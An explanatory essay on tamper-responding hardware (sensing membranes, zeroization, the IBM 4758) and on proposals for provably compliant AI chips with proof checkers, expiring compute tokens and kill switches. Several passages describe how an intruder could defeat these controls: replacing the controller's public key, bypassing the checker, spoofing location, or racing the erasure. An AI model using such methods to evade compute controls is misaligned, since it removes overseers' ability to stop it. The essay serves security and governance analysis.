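# Tamper-responding hardware and key erasure as a foundation for provably compliant chips

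## What tamper-responding hardware does and what a proof about it would have to say

Tamper-responding hardware is computing equipment that detects physical interference and responds automatically, usually by erasing the cryptographic keys it holds. A cryptographic key is a short secret number that lets its holder decrypt data or sign messages, so a thief who opens the device and finds no key gets only ordinary parts. Banks use these devices to protect customers' PINs. Some proposals for provably safe AI would add the same protection to AI chips that check a proof or a permission before they act. Proponents want a mathematical proof that every intrusion trips a sensor and that the keys are erased before the intruder can read them.

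### Hardware in an adversary's hands

Ordinary computer security assumes that the machine is running the software its owner installed. An operating system's permission checks protect a file only while that operating system is running. Someone with physical access to the machine can read its disk on another computer, or clip probes onto the wires between processor and memory and record the keys as they pass. The attacker can also change the software, as Ross Anderson points out in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*.

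Most organisations protect their computers by controlling access to the room. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000) calls guards, cameras and badge readers environmental security, and reserves the term physical security for a barrier around the computing system itself. Weingart, an engineer on IBM's secure hardware, drew this distinction because a thief can copy information without carrying anything out of the building, as they would have to with cash, and because someone allowed in the room may have no right to the cryptographic keys in the machine.

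The barrier around the machine becomes essential when a potential attacker controls the room. A pay-television card, for example, sits in the home of a customer who might profit from copying it. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance - a Cautionary Note* takes this as its standard case and assumes that attackers have unsupervised access to several examples of the target. They can ruin the first few while learning where the sensors are, and need to succeed only on the last. Guarded devices can be vulnerable too. The difficult opponent for bank equipment was the maintenance engineer, who, Anderson writes, could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

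Sometimes the parties who rely on a device also distrust one another. In *Computer Systems Established, Maintained, and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, Chaum (1979) argued that they can still build and repair a computer system they all trust if they can agree on a workable design.

### Resistance, evidence, detection, response

Tamper resistance is how hard something is to break into. Bank vaults and cash machines are both tamper-resistant, and Weingart describes cash machines with an inch-thick steel case around a cash box of the same thickness. Resistance only delays an attacker, and the length of the delay depends on the attacker's tools. Thieves with towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles began removing the whole machine. If an attacker works neatly and replaces what was cut away, the owner may never discover the loss.

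Tamper evidence is a lasting mark that shows an inspector that someone has broken into the device. An everyday example is a broken foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle. Weingart lists paint containing tiny balloons of a second colour that bleed when scratched, and aluminium heated to form a web of surface cracks that an inspector can compare with a photograph. These methods work only if somebody inspects the device, and they reveal tampering only after it has happened. That helps when the owner can cancel a stolen key, but not when a single use of the key does all the harm.

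Tamper detection means sensing interference as it happens. A burglar alarm does this with a magnetic contact on a window, which breaks a circuit when the window opens. The sensors around a computer may be a membrane of fine conductors, or monitors for temperature, voltage and radiation.

Tamper response is what a device does by itself once a sensor has tripped. For example, some cash-transport cases spray dye over the banknotes when a robber forces them open. A siren is a weaker response because it works only if people are near enough to come. Devices far from help need a response that works without people. For a device that holds keys, that response is zeroization, which means erasing the keys so that nobody can recover them. The idea is older than electronics. Anderson describes mechanical cipher machines that erased their key settings when someone opened the case. Engineers devised this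 mechanism because surprise attacks kept capturing key material before its keepers could destroy it.

Engineers divide these functions differently. Weingart's survey treats the alarm and the reaction together as "tamper responding", whereas Weingart's 1999 slides, *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses*, list all four separately. The US Defense Department's *What Is Anti Tamper* divides its measures into deter, impede, detect and respond. Separating detection from response is useful because a sensor can work perfectly without triggering the strongest available response. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, part of the manual for a commercial key-storage device, an intrusion into the chassis halts the device, but the device decommissions itself only if a particular policy is on.

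### Security modules, coprocessors and the master key

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a device that stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them. A bank's computer can send an HSM an encrypted PIN and receive a yes or a no, and the key that decrypted the PIN never leaves the box. Standards bodies use the broader term cryptographic module, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its glossary entry *cryptographic module* as the hardware, software and firmware that carry out approved security functions inside a cryptographic boundary. In the international standard for such modules, ISO/IEC (2025) define that boundary as an explicitly defined perimeter. FIPS 140, the US government standard, grades modules on four levels, with Level 4 the highest. Meeting either definition does not by itself guarantee protection, and ISO/IEC state that even conformity with the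 international standard is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure.

Anderson traces the HSM to the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a black box to manage bank PINs. Bankers had concluded that commercial operating systems would not keep PINs safe, especially from bank staff. The early devices were microcomputers in strong metal cases. They kept their keys in static RAM, which needs constant power to hold its contents, and the wire that powered it ran through switches on the lid. Lifting the lid broke the circuit and the keys faded, so the same circuit both detected the tampering and erased the keys. Maintenance crews therefore destroyed the keys each time they changed the batteries, and the bank's key custodians loaded them again afterwards.

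A secure coprocessor is an HSM that can also run general programs inside its protected boundary. An HSM offers a fixed set of operations, while a coprocessor can apply whatever rule its programmers write, such as signing a payment only if the account holds enough money. The boundary must therefore protect the program as well as the key, because an attacker who can alter the program can make it use the key without stealing it. Erasing the keys defends against this attack too, because a coprocessor without its keys can still compute but can no longer sign anything that others would accept as its own.

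An HSM may protect thousands of keys and, through them, far more data than would fit inside it. Erasing all of that within moments of a break-in would be impractical, since overwriting a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about seventeen minutes. Designers therefore use a key hierarchy. They encrypt each body of data under its own key, encrypt all of those keys under one master key, and keep only the master key in the fast-erasing memory. Everything else can be stored on an ordinary disk. A 256-bit master key occupies 32 bytes, and once it is erased, an attacker who holds the complete disk has only ciphertext and about 10^77 possible master keys to try.

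NIST's glossary entry for cryptographic erase, *CE*, describes the same technique, in which erasing the key makes it infeasible to recover the decrypted data. In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) study enclosures whose top key comes from electrical measurements of the enclosure itself, so damaging the enclosure destroys that key and every secret encrypted beneath it.

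The shortcut works only if the cipher is sound, since the data still exists in encrypted form. Erasure also has to reach the working copies of the key as well as the stored one, because a device in the middle of a calculation holds unencrypted keys in its processor. The design that Weingart describes clears the processor and key registers along with the key memory. Copies outside the device matter just as much, and its sensors can't protect them. Banks kept master-key components on paper or on memory chips in separate safes so that they could reload a machine after servicing, and Anderson found paper master keys for a cash machine in a branch's correspondence file, where any member of staff could look them up.

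NIST considers a key destroyed only if nobody can recover any information about its value. Losing power does not always erase a memory to that standard, because data can leave traces behind, an effect called remanence.

### What a formal proof is

A formal proof is a chain of logical steps, each small enough for a computer program to check, that leads from stated assumptions to a theorem. When the proof is about a machine, the assumptions include a model, which is a mathematical description of the machine's parts, the states they can be in and the ways they can change. The theorem is that some property, the specification, holds in every situation the model allows. This is a stronger result than testing gives, because a tester can try only a finite number of cases. But the theorem holds for the physical device only as far as the model matches it. Suppose the model of a circuit has an alarm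 wire that is either on or off, and an erase signal that follows one clock tick after the alarm. A proof that every alarm leads to an erase signal may be correct and still not cover an attacker who holds the supply voltage at a level where the circuit misbehaves.

Weingart describes this gap, though not in terms of proof. Makers specify the range in which their components work, but often incompletely. A chip may tolerate high temperature or low voltage alone, while its behaviour under both together is undefined. Abnormal voltages can also make a processor misread instructions or cause an erasing circuit to fail. His remedy, which engineers call environmental failure protection, is to determine a safe operating range and add circuits that shut the device down or erase its keys when conditions leave that range. These circuits protect a proof's assumptions, but they are themselves hardware with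 an operating range.

A model can also be accurate but leave out the part that matters. The IBM 4758, a well-known secure coprocessor, had a formally verified operating system, but Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the 4758's banking application leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of commands. The proof covered the operating system but not the application's commands, which contained the flaws.

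### The three-part claim

The promise that every intrusion is detected and the keys are gone in time needs sharper wording before anyone can try to prove it. The word "every" needs a limit, since no device withstands all conceivable physics. That limit is the attack class, the set of physical actions that the claim covers. A class might consist of drilling from any direction with bits of 0.3 millimetres or wider, which is the size that the enclosures of Garb and colleagues are meant to stop, while the device stays within a stated range of temperature and voltage. Given such a class, the promise becomes three statements that must all be true:

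1. Every attack in the class trips a sensor.
2. The alarm always triggers erasure.
3. Erasure finishes before the key can be read and leaves nothing behind.

Each statement can fail while the other two hold. The first fails if Weingart's "brain surgery" attacker cuts away the protective filling with a knife and stops just short of the sensor, so the sensor never trips. The second fails if the maintenance engineer who disabled the sensors on an earlier visit left a sensor that still trips but whose signal no longer reaches the erasing circuit. The third fails if the erasing circuit starts promptly but works too slowly or leaves a readable trace.

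The third statement contains a race, and the race has a simple condition:

detection time + response time + erasure time < time needed to read the key

Timing starts when the attack reaches the protected boundary. Detection time runs until a sensor's reading crosses the alarm threshold, response time from then until erasure begins, and erasure time from the start of erasure until the key cannot be recovered. The condition has to hold for every attack in the class, not just on average, because the attacker chooses which attack to use.

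Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device's sensors detect a drill after 2 milliseconds, the alarm circuit takes 0.1 milliseconds to start the eraser, and the eraser takes 0.5 milliseconds. The key is gone after 2.6 milliseconds. If the driller needs 5 seconds to get from the boundary to the memory chip and make contact, that is nearly two thousand times longer than the device needs to erase the key. Now suppose another attacker advances a fine probe so gently that the sensor reading crosses the threshold only after 6 seconds. If this probe also needs 5 seconds to reach the key, the attacker gets the key a second before the sensors detect the probe, even though the alarm circuit and the eraser work exactly as before.

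Real detection times can be longer than 2 milliseconds. Garb and colleagues report that measuring one of the 128 electrical values in their enclosure takes 390 microseconds, and measuring all of them takes 50 milliseconds. A device that relied on repeating this full set of measurements could take up to 50 milliseconds to detect a breach. The invented 5-second drill would still take about 100 times as long.

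An attacker could also use explosives to destroy the erasing circuit before it cuts power to the memory. Weingart considers shaped charges, small explosives that drive a jet of material forward, and puts their penetration speed near 25,000 feet per second, or about 7.6 kilometres per second, so a jet crosses a centimetre in a little over a microsecond. On Weingart's estimate, the attacker then has from a few seconds to a minute to enter the package and reapply power before the contents decay. The erasure time in the condition therefore rises from a fraction of a millisecond to however long the memory takes to fade by itself. A proof that assumed a working eraser would miss this attack.

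A theorem covering all three statements would therefore need a model of the tools in the attack class and how they cut, the sensors and their thresholds, the alarm circuit and its power supply, the eraser, and the physics of the memory. It would also need to cover false alarms, which the three statements leave out, because a device that erased its keys at every tremor would satisfy them and be useless. Anderson notes that static RAM below about −20 °C can keep its contents for several seconds without power, which is a good reason to erase the keys when a device gets that cold. But aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, and he and his colleagues have bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

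## The proposal for provably compliant hardware

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who founded Beneficial AI Research, argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) for controlling advanced AI with hardware that is proven to follow its rules. They worry about AI systems skilled enough to find any security hole and to persuade, bribe or blackmail any human guard. Even such a system could not prove a false theorem, and a short program can check whether a proof is valid. They therefore proposed putting a proof checker inside any machine that an AI could use to do serious harm, such as a DNA synthesiser, a military drone or a GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI. The machine would act only on requests that came with a valid proof that they followed its rules.

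### Proof-carrying code and the GPU that checks it

Tegmark and Omohundro define provably compliant hardware (PCH) as hardware that provably meets a formal specification. One of their examples is a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. The "if" half requires only that the right key work, which is ordinary engineering. The "only if" half requires that nothing else open the lock, including picking, freezing or drilling it. Proving this half means proving something about attackers as well as the lock, which is why the proposal includes tamper detection.

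A provable contract is the secure hardware that does the checking. The name comes from smart contracts, blockchain programs that make a payment when set conditions hold. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical actions. A provable contract, if it works, makes a violation physically impossible, whereas a law deters people with the threat of a penalty. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose provable meta-contracts, which set the rules for changing other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

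Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will satisfy a stated specification. George Necula proposed it in the late 1990s for much simpler properties than AI safety. For example, a specification might let a program write only to memory addresses 0 to 999. The program starts a counter at 0. Before each write it tests whether the counter is below 1,000, then it writes to the address that the counter gives and adds 1. The counter starts at 0 and only grows, so it is never negative, and the test ensures that it is below 1,000 at every write, so every write lands between 0 and 999. The checker verifies this proof without running the program, and the result does not depend on who wrote the program or why. If someone changes the test to "below 1,001", the last step of the proof no longer follows, and the checker rejects the program.

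A GPU built as PCH would treat every program this way:

1. The GPU holds a specification and a proof checker in protected hardware.
2. A user submits a program together with a proof.
3. The checker goes through the proof line by line and confirms that its conclusion is about this exact program and this specification.
4. If every line holds, the GPU runs the program. If any line fails, or the proof is missing, the program never starts.

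Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. They also suggest that the operating system could keep a record of the proofs it has checked, so that it checks each program's proof only once. That record needs as much protection as the checker, because an intruder who adds an entry can run a program that has no proof.

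A demanding specification would exclude most of today's AI. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily, and they expect that powerful programs passing the check will generally not be neural networks. They would use AI to write conventional code, or to extract it from a trained network. Several of their suggested uses for PCH could come sooner, because the chip only has to check a permission, a date or a location, without any proof about the AI itself.

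### Permissions that run out

A GPU on a "crypto drip" needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep computing. Tegmark and Omohundro credit the idea to Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Aguirre (2022), in *Crypto-fed Computation*, sketched several versions and warned that hardware security was not his field. In one version, the chip and a separate controller exchange signed messages. Each signs with a private key that nobody else can read and holds the other's public key to check the signatures it receives.

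1. At set-up, the chip and the controller exchange public keys.
2. The chip sends a signed request to do, say, 10^18 more operations, which is about 17 minutes of work for a chip that does 10^15 a second.
3. The controller checks the signature and sends back a signed permission, or nothing.
4. The chip checks the controller's signature and raises its allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or drops to a small fraction of its normal speed.

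The controller's records show how much each chip is computing, and whoever runs the controller can stop a chip by withholding tokens. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a regulator issuing tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its own machines.

Their AI kill switch is the same mechanism with tokens that expire soon after issue. If the issuer stops supplying tokens, every system that depends on them halts when its last ones expire. They compare this to breeding bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape the laboratory. With ten-minute tokens, an operator can stop everything within ten minutes, but an eleven-minute network fault also stops everything. Day-long tokens would outlast that fault but could leave a runaway system operating for up to a day.

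Two more uses depend on measuring time or location instead of on a token. "Mortal AI" is code with a built-in expiry date, after which PCH will not run it, so the chip needs a clock that nobody can turn back. Geofenced AI runs only in permitted places, which requires a satellite-positioning module that is itself PCH.

### What an intruder gains by reading or replacing a key

All of these uses assume that the chip is intact, but its owner may be the person with the strongest reason to defeat it. In Aguirre's signed-message scheme, the chip holds two keys, and an intruder who gets inside can attack either one, with different results.

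If the intruder reads the chip's private key, the chip itself behaves as before and still stops when the permissions stop. But a laptop that holds the key can now sign requests in the chip's name, or sign false reports that the chip is idle or in an approved building. If the intruder loads the key into ten similar chips, a single permission for 10^18 operations works on all ten, because each checks the same valid signature. If the designer had used one secret shared by chip and controller, instead of separate private and public keys, the intruder could also forge the permissions.

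An intruder could instead leave the private key alone and replace the controller's public key. Reading that key gains nothing, since it is public, but the chip uses it to check that permissions are genuine. The intruder generates a new pair of keys, writes the public one over the controller's, and signs permissions with the private one. The chip accepts them while working exactly as designed. It keeps running even if the real controller stops sending permissions, so the crypto drip and the kill switch both fail. The controller's operator sees only that the chip has stopped sending requests, which would also happen if it were broken or unplugged.

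Aguirre describes another scheme that reveals even less to someone who reads the chip. The chip stores only hashes, scrambled versions of the permission codes from which nobody can feasibly recover the codes. But an intruder who can write to that memory can store hashes of codes they made up, or erase the record of which codes have been used and reuse them.

Proof checking needs no secret, but physical tampering can defeat it in a similar way. An intruder can swap the specification for one that every program satisfies, or replace the checker with a circuit that always approves. They can also leave the checker intact but cut its output wire and send the GPU a constant approval signal.

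Erasing the keys solves only part of this problem, because someone who opens an AI chip may want its computing power, not its secrets. If tampering erases the private key but leaves the processor working, the intruder can install their own public key and use a fast processor without restrictions. The chip could still train a model, although it could no longer pass as compliant to anyone who checked its signature, which matters for treaties and cloud customers. The tamper response therefore has to remove something the chip needs to run, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest fuses and other destructive parts that would incapacitate the hardware.

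A geofence can fail even if all the chip's keys are secure, because the positioning module calculates its location from faint radio signals that a transmitter beside the antenna can imitate. Tegmark and Omohundro treat sensors as a separate research problem for this reason. They give the example of an attacker altering a video camera's stream, and propose combining several sensors and checking that their readings agree.

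### The two demands in section 9.9

Tegmark and Omohundro write in section 9.9 that the core of the system's security rests on the hardware that checks proofs, and that tamper detection is critical to it. The section, titled "Create provable formal models of tamper detection", is a single paragraph in an appendix of challenge problems that they encourage readers to take up. It contains no model of a sensor and no theorem, and they end it by calling for someone to flesh out the approach and make it formal.

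In that paragraph, they first say that the design of the proof-checking hardware should ideally be "provably safe against specified levels of attack", but later write that "for provable security, we'd like proofs of detection of *every* physically possible attack".

A proof of safety against specified levels of attack covers only the class of attacks the designer chooses. For example, a theorem about drills 0.3 millimetres or wider remains true even if someone gets in with a 0.2-millimetre drill. The designer can then widen the class to include narrower drills and try to prove safety again.

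A claim to detect every physically possible attack has no such boundary. The model would have to include tools that nobody has invented, and a single undetected method would refute the claim. For example, an antenna near the case could record the chip's radio emissions, and this may not disturb anything that a sensor inside could measure. Shielding might block the emissions, but it is a form of tamper resistance and would not help prove that the hardware detects attacks.

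The universal goal is narrower in one respect, because it covers only detecting tampering, not the erasure that has to follow. The bounded goal covers safety as a whole, so a proof of it would have to include the erasure too, unless the device relied only on resisting tampering.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware. They want the wider system to survive the loss, and propose networks of provable contracts that send one another warnings of attacks. Destroying the hardware does not endanger its secrets unless the attack leaves the memory intact, as the shaped charges Weingart describes might.

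A device in their example might carry sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, electromagnetic radiation, acceleration and pressure. A precise contract would specify when the device should warn the network and when it should delete sensitive information. This distinction is useful because a small rise in temperature may justify alerting the operator but not deleting the keys.

They also suggest a physical counterpart to zeroization, which would destroy a laboratory's dangerous chemicals or biological materials when someone breaks in. This would be harder to do in time. Erasing a 32-byte key can take a fraction of a millisecond, but destroying a freezer full of samples requires heat or chemicals, which need time to work. Triggering the system by mistake would also do more harm, since a bank can reload its keys from a safe but a laboratory may have no duplicate of a sample.

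Destructive responses stop an adversary from taking over the hardware, but Tegmark and Omohundro note that they also make denial-of-service attacks easy, where the attacker only wants to stop the owner from using the machine. For example, if chips erase themselves when shaken, a saboteur could disable them by shaking the rack. False alarms would disable chips even without an attack. If each chip raised one every ten years on average, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose about 27 a day.

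Proving either goal depends on two of the other challenge problems. One is to build the formal framework for PCH, which would have to bound the error in treating a physical object as a computation. The other concerns flaws introduced during manufacturing. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a demonstrated attack in which a hidden capacitor charges each time the chip executes a rare instruction and eventually opens a back door. A tamper sensor would not catch this, because the chip was altered before the sensor was switched on.

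### Restatements and work since 2023

Omohundro and Tegmark were more confident when speaking about the proposal. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in October 2023, *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro described provable contracts as small secured devices that check proofs, and said he thought every piece of the plan either existed or was coming fairly soon. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk that December, Tegmark (2023) used "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. But the law he proposed in that talk would require only quantitative safety bounds, like those regulators require for the side effects of drugs. A sensor that misses one attack in a million could satisfy that law without making the harm impossible.

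In August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* listed provable hardware among the projects they wanted to see, with tamper-evident sensors and secure memory as components. Almost a year after the original paper, the project's initial goal was still to demonstrate that it was possible to build hardware with mathematically provable security properties.

Omohundro stated the aim most precisely in the discussion under that post, where he wrote that any formal security claim "will always be relative to a specified class of attackers", and that for the most secure infrastructure the class should be "any agent which obeys the laws of physics". This combines the two goals of section 9.9 into one, with the widest possible class of attackers. He added that provable contracts would sense any form of physical tampering and erase their keys. In another 2024 exchange,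 about DNA synthesisers, he described the hardware as similar to Apple's Secure Enclave, the part of Apple's chips that stores keys, but with "provably effective tamper sensing".

In forum replies, Omohundro has also explained why he thinks physics can set the limit. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known physics accounts for every experiment at energies below 10^11 electronvolts and away from extreme gravity. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so drills, probes and lasers are all well inside this range. Going beyond it would take something like a giant particle accelerator, and Omohundro thinks designers could calculate the time and energy an AI would need to do so.

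That argument limits what attackers can do, but it does not describe how a particular device will respond. Engineers predict a sensor's behaviour with a stack of simplified models rather than from particle physics, and each model holds only while the layer beneath it behaves as expected. Omohundro himself gives the best counterexample. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows, which cannot happen in the digital model that programmers use. He would extend the formal model to cover the electrical physics of the memory, which is a sensible repair for a known attack. A proof against every physical agent, however, would need the right extension in advance for every unknown attack.

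Omohundro also grants that where chance is involved, a proof can often only bound the probability of failure. He warns that an adversary may be able to influence quantities that look random. Tamper sensors are noisy, so a theorem about them would probably give only such a bound, and it would have to show that an attacker cannot influence the noise.

Physical work has been slow to start. Formal proof is well established for the logic of digital chips, partly because Intel funded research on it after the division error in its Pentium processor. When a commenter raised this history, Omohundro replied that chip companies had concentrated on the correctness of digital circuits, and that many other physical attack surfaces remained. Another project in the 2024 post is a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick, a much simpler object than a tamper-sensing chip. Zac Hatfield-Dodds bet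 $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would produce one on terms that required a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10 per cent, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months.

Proposals for AI chips have kept tamper response but dropped the demand for a proof that covers every attack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), for instance, proposes an enclosure around the chip and an added processor that enforces rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such schemes, describes hardware-based remote enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

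Omohundro's own emphasis has also shifted. *Regulating AGI* (2025) still proposes provable contracts, but now describes them as proof-checking software that runs on secure hardware or a blockchain. He notes that someone with physical access can probe and alter a device with tools as powerful as electron microscopes, and that devices in an adversary's possession are much harder to secure than those protected by a data centre's guards and fences. He therefore favours arrangements that require trust in only some of the hardware. An untrusted machine in an untrusted country can do the computing and return a result with a proof, which a trusted device elsewhere checks.

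This leaves much less hardware to protect against tampering, since the trusted part could be one box about the size of a bank's security module. It works for answers that someone else can check, such as whether a program meets its specification. It helps less with the crypto drip or the geofence, because those restrictions have to hold on the GPU itself, which the adversary holds.

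## The IBM 4758: how one device senses intrusion and erases its keys

The IBM 4758, a secure coprocessor that went on sale in August 1997, is a plug-in card for an ordinary server. It contains a complete small computer with memory, encryption circuits, a random-number generator and a 66 MHz 486 processor like those in early-1990s desktop PCs. Smith and Weingart developed the design from earlier prototypes with colleagues at IBM's research laboratory, and describe it in *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (1999). In November 1998, the 4758 became the first device to earn a FIPS 140 Level 4 certificate.

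One design goal in IBM's *Security Policy* (1998) for this commercial card is that, under attack, it destroys each program's secrets before the adversary can reach the memory that holds them. The third statement of the three-part claim describes the same race between erasure and the adversary.

### Shield, potting and membrane

Weingart's drawing in *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security* shows five layers. From the outside in, they are a metal shield, potting (a filler poured around a device and left to set), the tamper-sensing membrane, an inner cover and the circuit card.

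The shield is grounded, so it blocks outside interference and weakens the radio signals that the circuits give off. It has no sensor, so an attacker can cut it away without setting off an alarm. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* places the aluminium shielding inside the membrane, where an attacker can't cut a slot in it to act as an antenna. Both accounts could be right if the inner cover in Weingart's drawing is Anderson's aluminium layer, which would put metal on both sides of the membrane.

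IBM's earlier designs show why the potting and the membrane have to match. In the mid-1980s, its µABYSS prototype had loops of fine nichrome wire around the device, set in epoxy, and a drill or a laser would break the wire. But an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy away until the wires were exposed, then connect a shunt, a second wire that carries the current around one section of the first. The attacker could then cut that section without the alarm circuit detecting a break.

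The 4758's nonmetallic conductors are much harder to find and to shunt. *Tamper Resistance* describes them as four overlapping zig-zag patterns doped into a sheet of urethane, a type of plastic, and says the potting is chemically similar to the sheet. A blade or solvent that removes the potting will tend to remove the conductors too, and Smith and Weingart considered it nearly impossible to get through one without affecting the other.

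IBM wrapped the flexible sheet around the package like gift wrap before adding the potting. A thin flexible cable carries power and data out between the folds of the sheet, because an ordinary connector would have left a hole. The wrapping makes it hard to get heat out of the package, which limits how fast the parts inside can run.

The width and spacing of the conductors determine how wide a drill must be before it is certain to cut one. Suppose the conductors are parallel lines 0.1 millimetres wide, separated by gaps of 0.2 millimetres (these dimensions are invented). A drill wider than 0.2 millimetres must touch a line wherever it enters. To be certain of severing one, it must be wider than 0.4 millimetres, because a narrower drill could land squarely over a gap and only nick the line on each side. Adding a second layer with the same pattern, shifted sideways by 0.15 millimetres, reduces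 that width to 0.25 millimetres.

A nick is much harder to detect than a break. Halving a line's width over 0.2 millimetres adds as much resistance as making the line 0.2 millimetres longer. On a line two metres long, that raises the resistance by 0.01 per cent, and warming the card by a degree can change it by more. The monitoring circuit therefore needs a threshold, and it misses damage that changes the resistance by less.

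The 4758's circuit detects breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity, both within a layer and between layers. A metal cutter can cause a short circuit without severing anything, by touching two conductors as it passes. The acids that some attackers use to dissolve potting can do the same, because highly ionic liquids conduct electricity, as Weingart notes in a survey.

A designer could prove the geometric guarantee for a straight drill, assuming the lines lie exactly where the drawing puts them. The claim that nobody can expose a conductor and shunt it rests on failed attempts to do so. Smith and Weingart reported that IBM's team had failed to defeat its own card, but they also wrote that "no provably tamper-proof system exists" and described physical security as a continuing race between defender and attacker. Anderson's group put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between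 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. That is good evidence, since the group had broken many other devices, but the two teams' attempts cover only the methods they thought of and could afford.

### Readings that reset the card and readings that erase it

An attacker could leave the membrane alone and change the conditions around the card instead. The 4758 therefore also monitors its supply voltages, its temperature and ionising radiation, and it has two main responses. A reset stops the processor but leaves the keys in place, and the card starts again when conditions return to normal. Erasure destroys the keys for good. Combining the two IBM accounts gives these rules:

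| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| A membrane conductor breaks, shorts or changes | Erase |
| Supply voltage below the processor's working level | Reset until it recovers |
| Supply voltage above the upper limit | Erase |
| Temperature above the operating limit, within the storage limit | Reset |
| Temperature above the storage limit | Erase |
| Temperature below a set minimum | Erase |
| Significant ionising radiation | Erase |
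| Battery low | Warning |
| Battery failed | Erase |

Low supply voltage cannot count as tampering because it occurs every time someone switches off the computer. The card only has to stop the processor from running at low voltage. Voltage above the upper limit does not occur in a normal shutdown, and it can damage the circuits that respond to tampering.

The card erases its keys as soon as it detects cold or radiation because it may not be able to erase them later. Either condition can make a memory chip keep its contents even after its power connection has been shorted to ground.

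Irregular clock signals trigger neither response. An attacker might add or drop clock pulses to make the processor skip an instruction, such as one that checks a password. The 4758 generates its own clock internally, so a distorted signal from the host computer does not reach the processor in that form.

IBM's 2004 data sheet for Model 2, a later version of the card, lists temperature ranges of 10 to 40 °C for operation, 1 to 60 °C for storage and −15 to 60 °C for shipping. According to the data sheet, leaving these ranges activates the tamper sensors and makes the card permanently inoperable. That is stricter than the design Smith and Weingart describe, in which a card running at 45 °C would only reset. Perhaps IBM preferred to give customers a simple rule with some margin.

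The data sheet also sets a minimum operating air pressure of 768 millibars, which corresponds to an altitude of about 2,300 metres. A card running in Bogotá, at about 2,600 metres, would be outside its specification. Smith and Weingart mention no pressure sensor, so it is not clear what would trip at that altitude.

The lower shipping limit is a compromise. Weingart's survey puts the temperature at which memory begins to hold its contents without power just below freezing. If the sensor trips only near −15 °C, an attacker has about 15 degrees in which erasure may already be slower than at room temperature. A higher threshold would close that gap but disable more cards in transit.

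### Erasing keys by removing their power

The card's secrets are in static RAM that runs on batteries when the computer is off. When a sensor trips, the response circuit disconnects the memory's power input from its supply and connects it to ground. Engineers call this crowbarring, after the idea of dropping a crowbar across the terminals. Disconnecting the supply alone would be much slower, because the chip and the parts around it store some charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memory's supply line holds 3 volts on one microfarad of capacitance and the idle chip draws one microamp. After a plain disconnection, the voltage falls by one volt per second, so the memory has some power for about three seconds. With a one-ohm path to ground, the voltage falls below 0.1 volts in about 3.4 microseconds.

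A memory chip can also draw current through its data, address and control lines, so an attacker could try to keep it powered through them while its main supply is grounded. To prevent this, when the circuit crowbars the memory, it also switches all these lines to a high-impedance state, in which they carry almost no current.

Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, judged that a software response to tampering, such as overwriting the keys with zeros, would be unreliable and too slow. Overwriting needs a processor that keeps working until it finishes, but an attacker may have just drilled through the processor, and a card in a drawer has only its batteries for power.

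Flash memory, which holds the card's programs and bulk data, is harder to erase because it keeps its contents without power. Erasing it takes energy, and Dyer and colleagues state that no tamper-responding hardware can guarantee having enough. IBM therefore left the flash out of the tamper response. Anyone willing to destroy a card can read its flash, so programs must follow the key hierarchy and encrypt secrets under a key in the battery-backed memory before storing them there.

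After erasing the keys, the circuit holds the rest of the card in reset. Someone already inside the package might undo the reset. Dyer and colleagues accept that a damaged card might then still run its application software, though it could no longer prove that it was a genuine 4758.

### Sensors that never switch off

An attacker can take the card out of the computer and work on it on a bench, so the sensors cannot depend on the computer's power. They run on the same batteries as the key memory. An attacker who cuts power to the sensors therefore also cuts power to the memory, and the keys survive only for the short time it takes to fade.

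The card warns its owner when its batteries are low and treats their failure as tampering. The voltage that counts as failure must be higher than the voltage at which the sensing circuit stops working. Otherwise, near the end of a battery's life, the memory would still hold its keys after the sensors could no longer respond.

The batteries are on the card but outside the sealed package. Removing the old ones while the card is unplugged erases the keys and makes the card unusable. IBM supplied a temporary battery holder for the replacement procedure, presumably to keep the memory and sensors powered throughout.

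Weingart noted that all the physical security had to run on limited battery power. For example, using made-up numbers, a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery lasts about 11 years if it supplies 10 microamps, but only a little over one year at 100 microamps. A designer can save current by measuring the membrane less often, but detecting an intrusion then takes longer, which gives the attacker more time.

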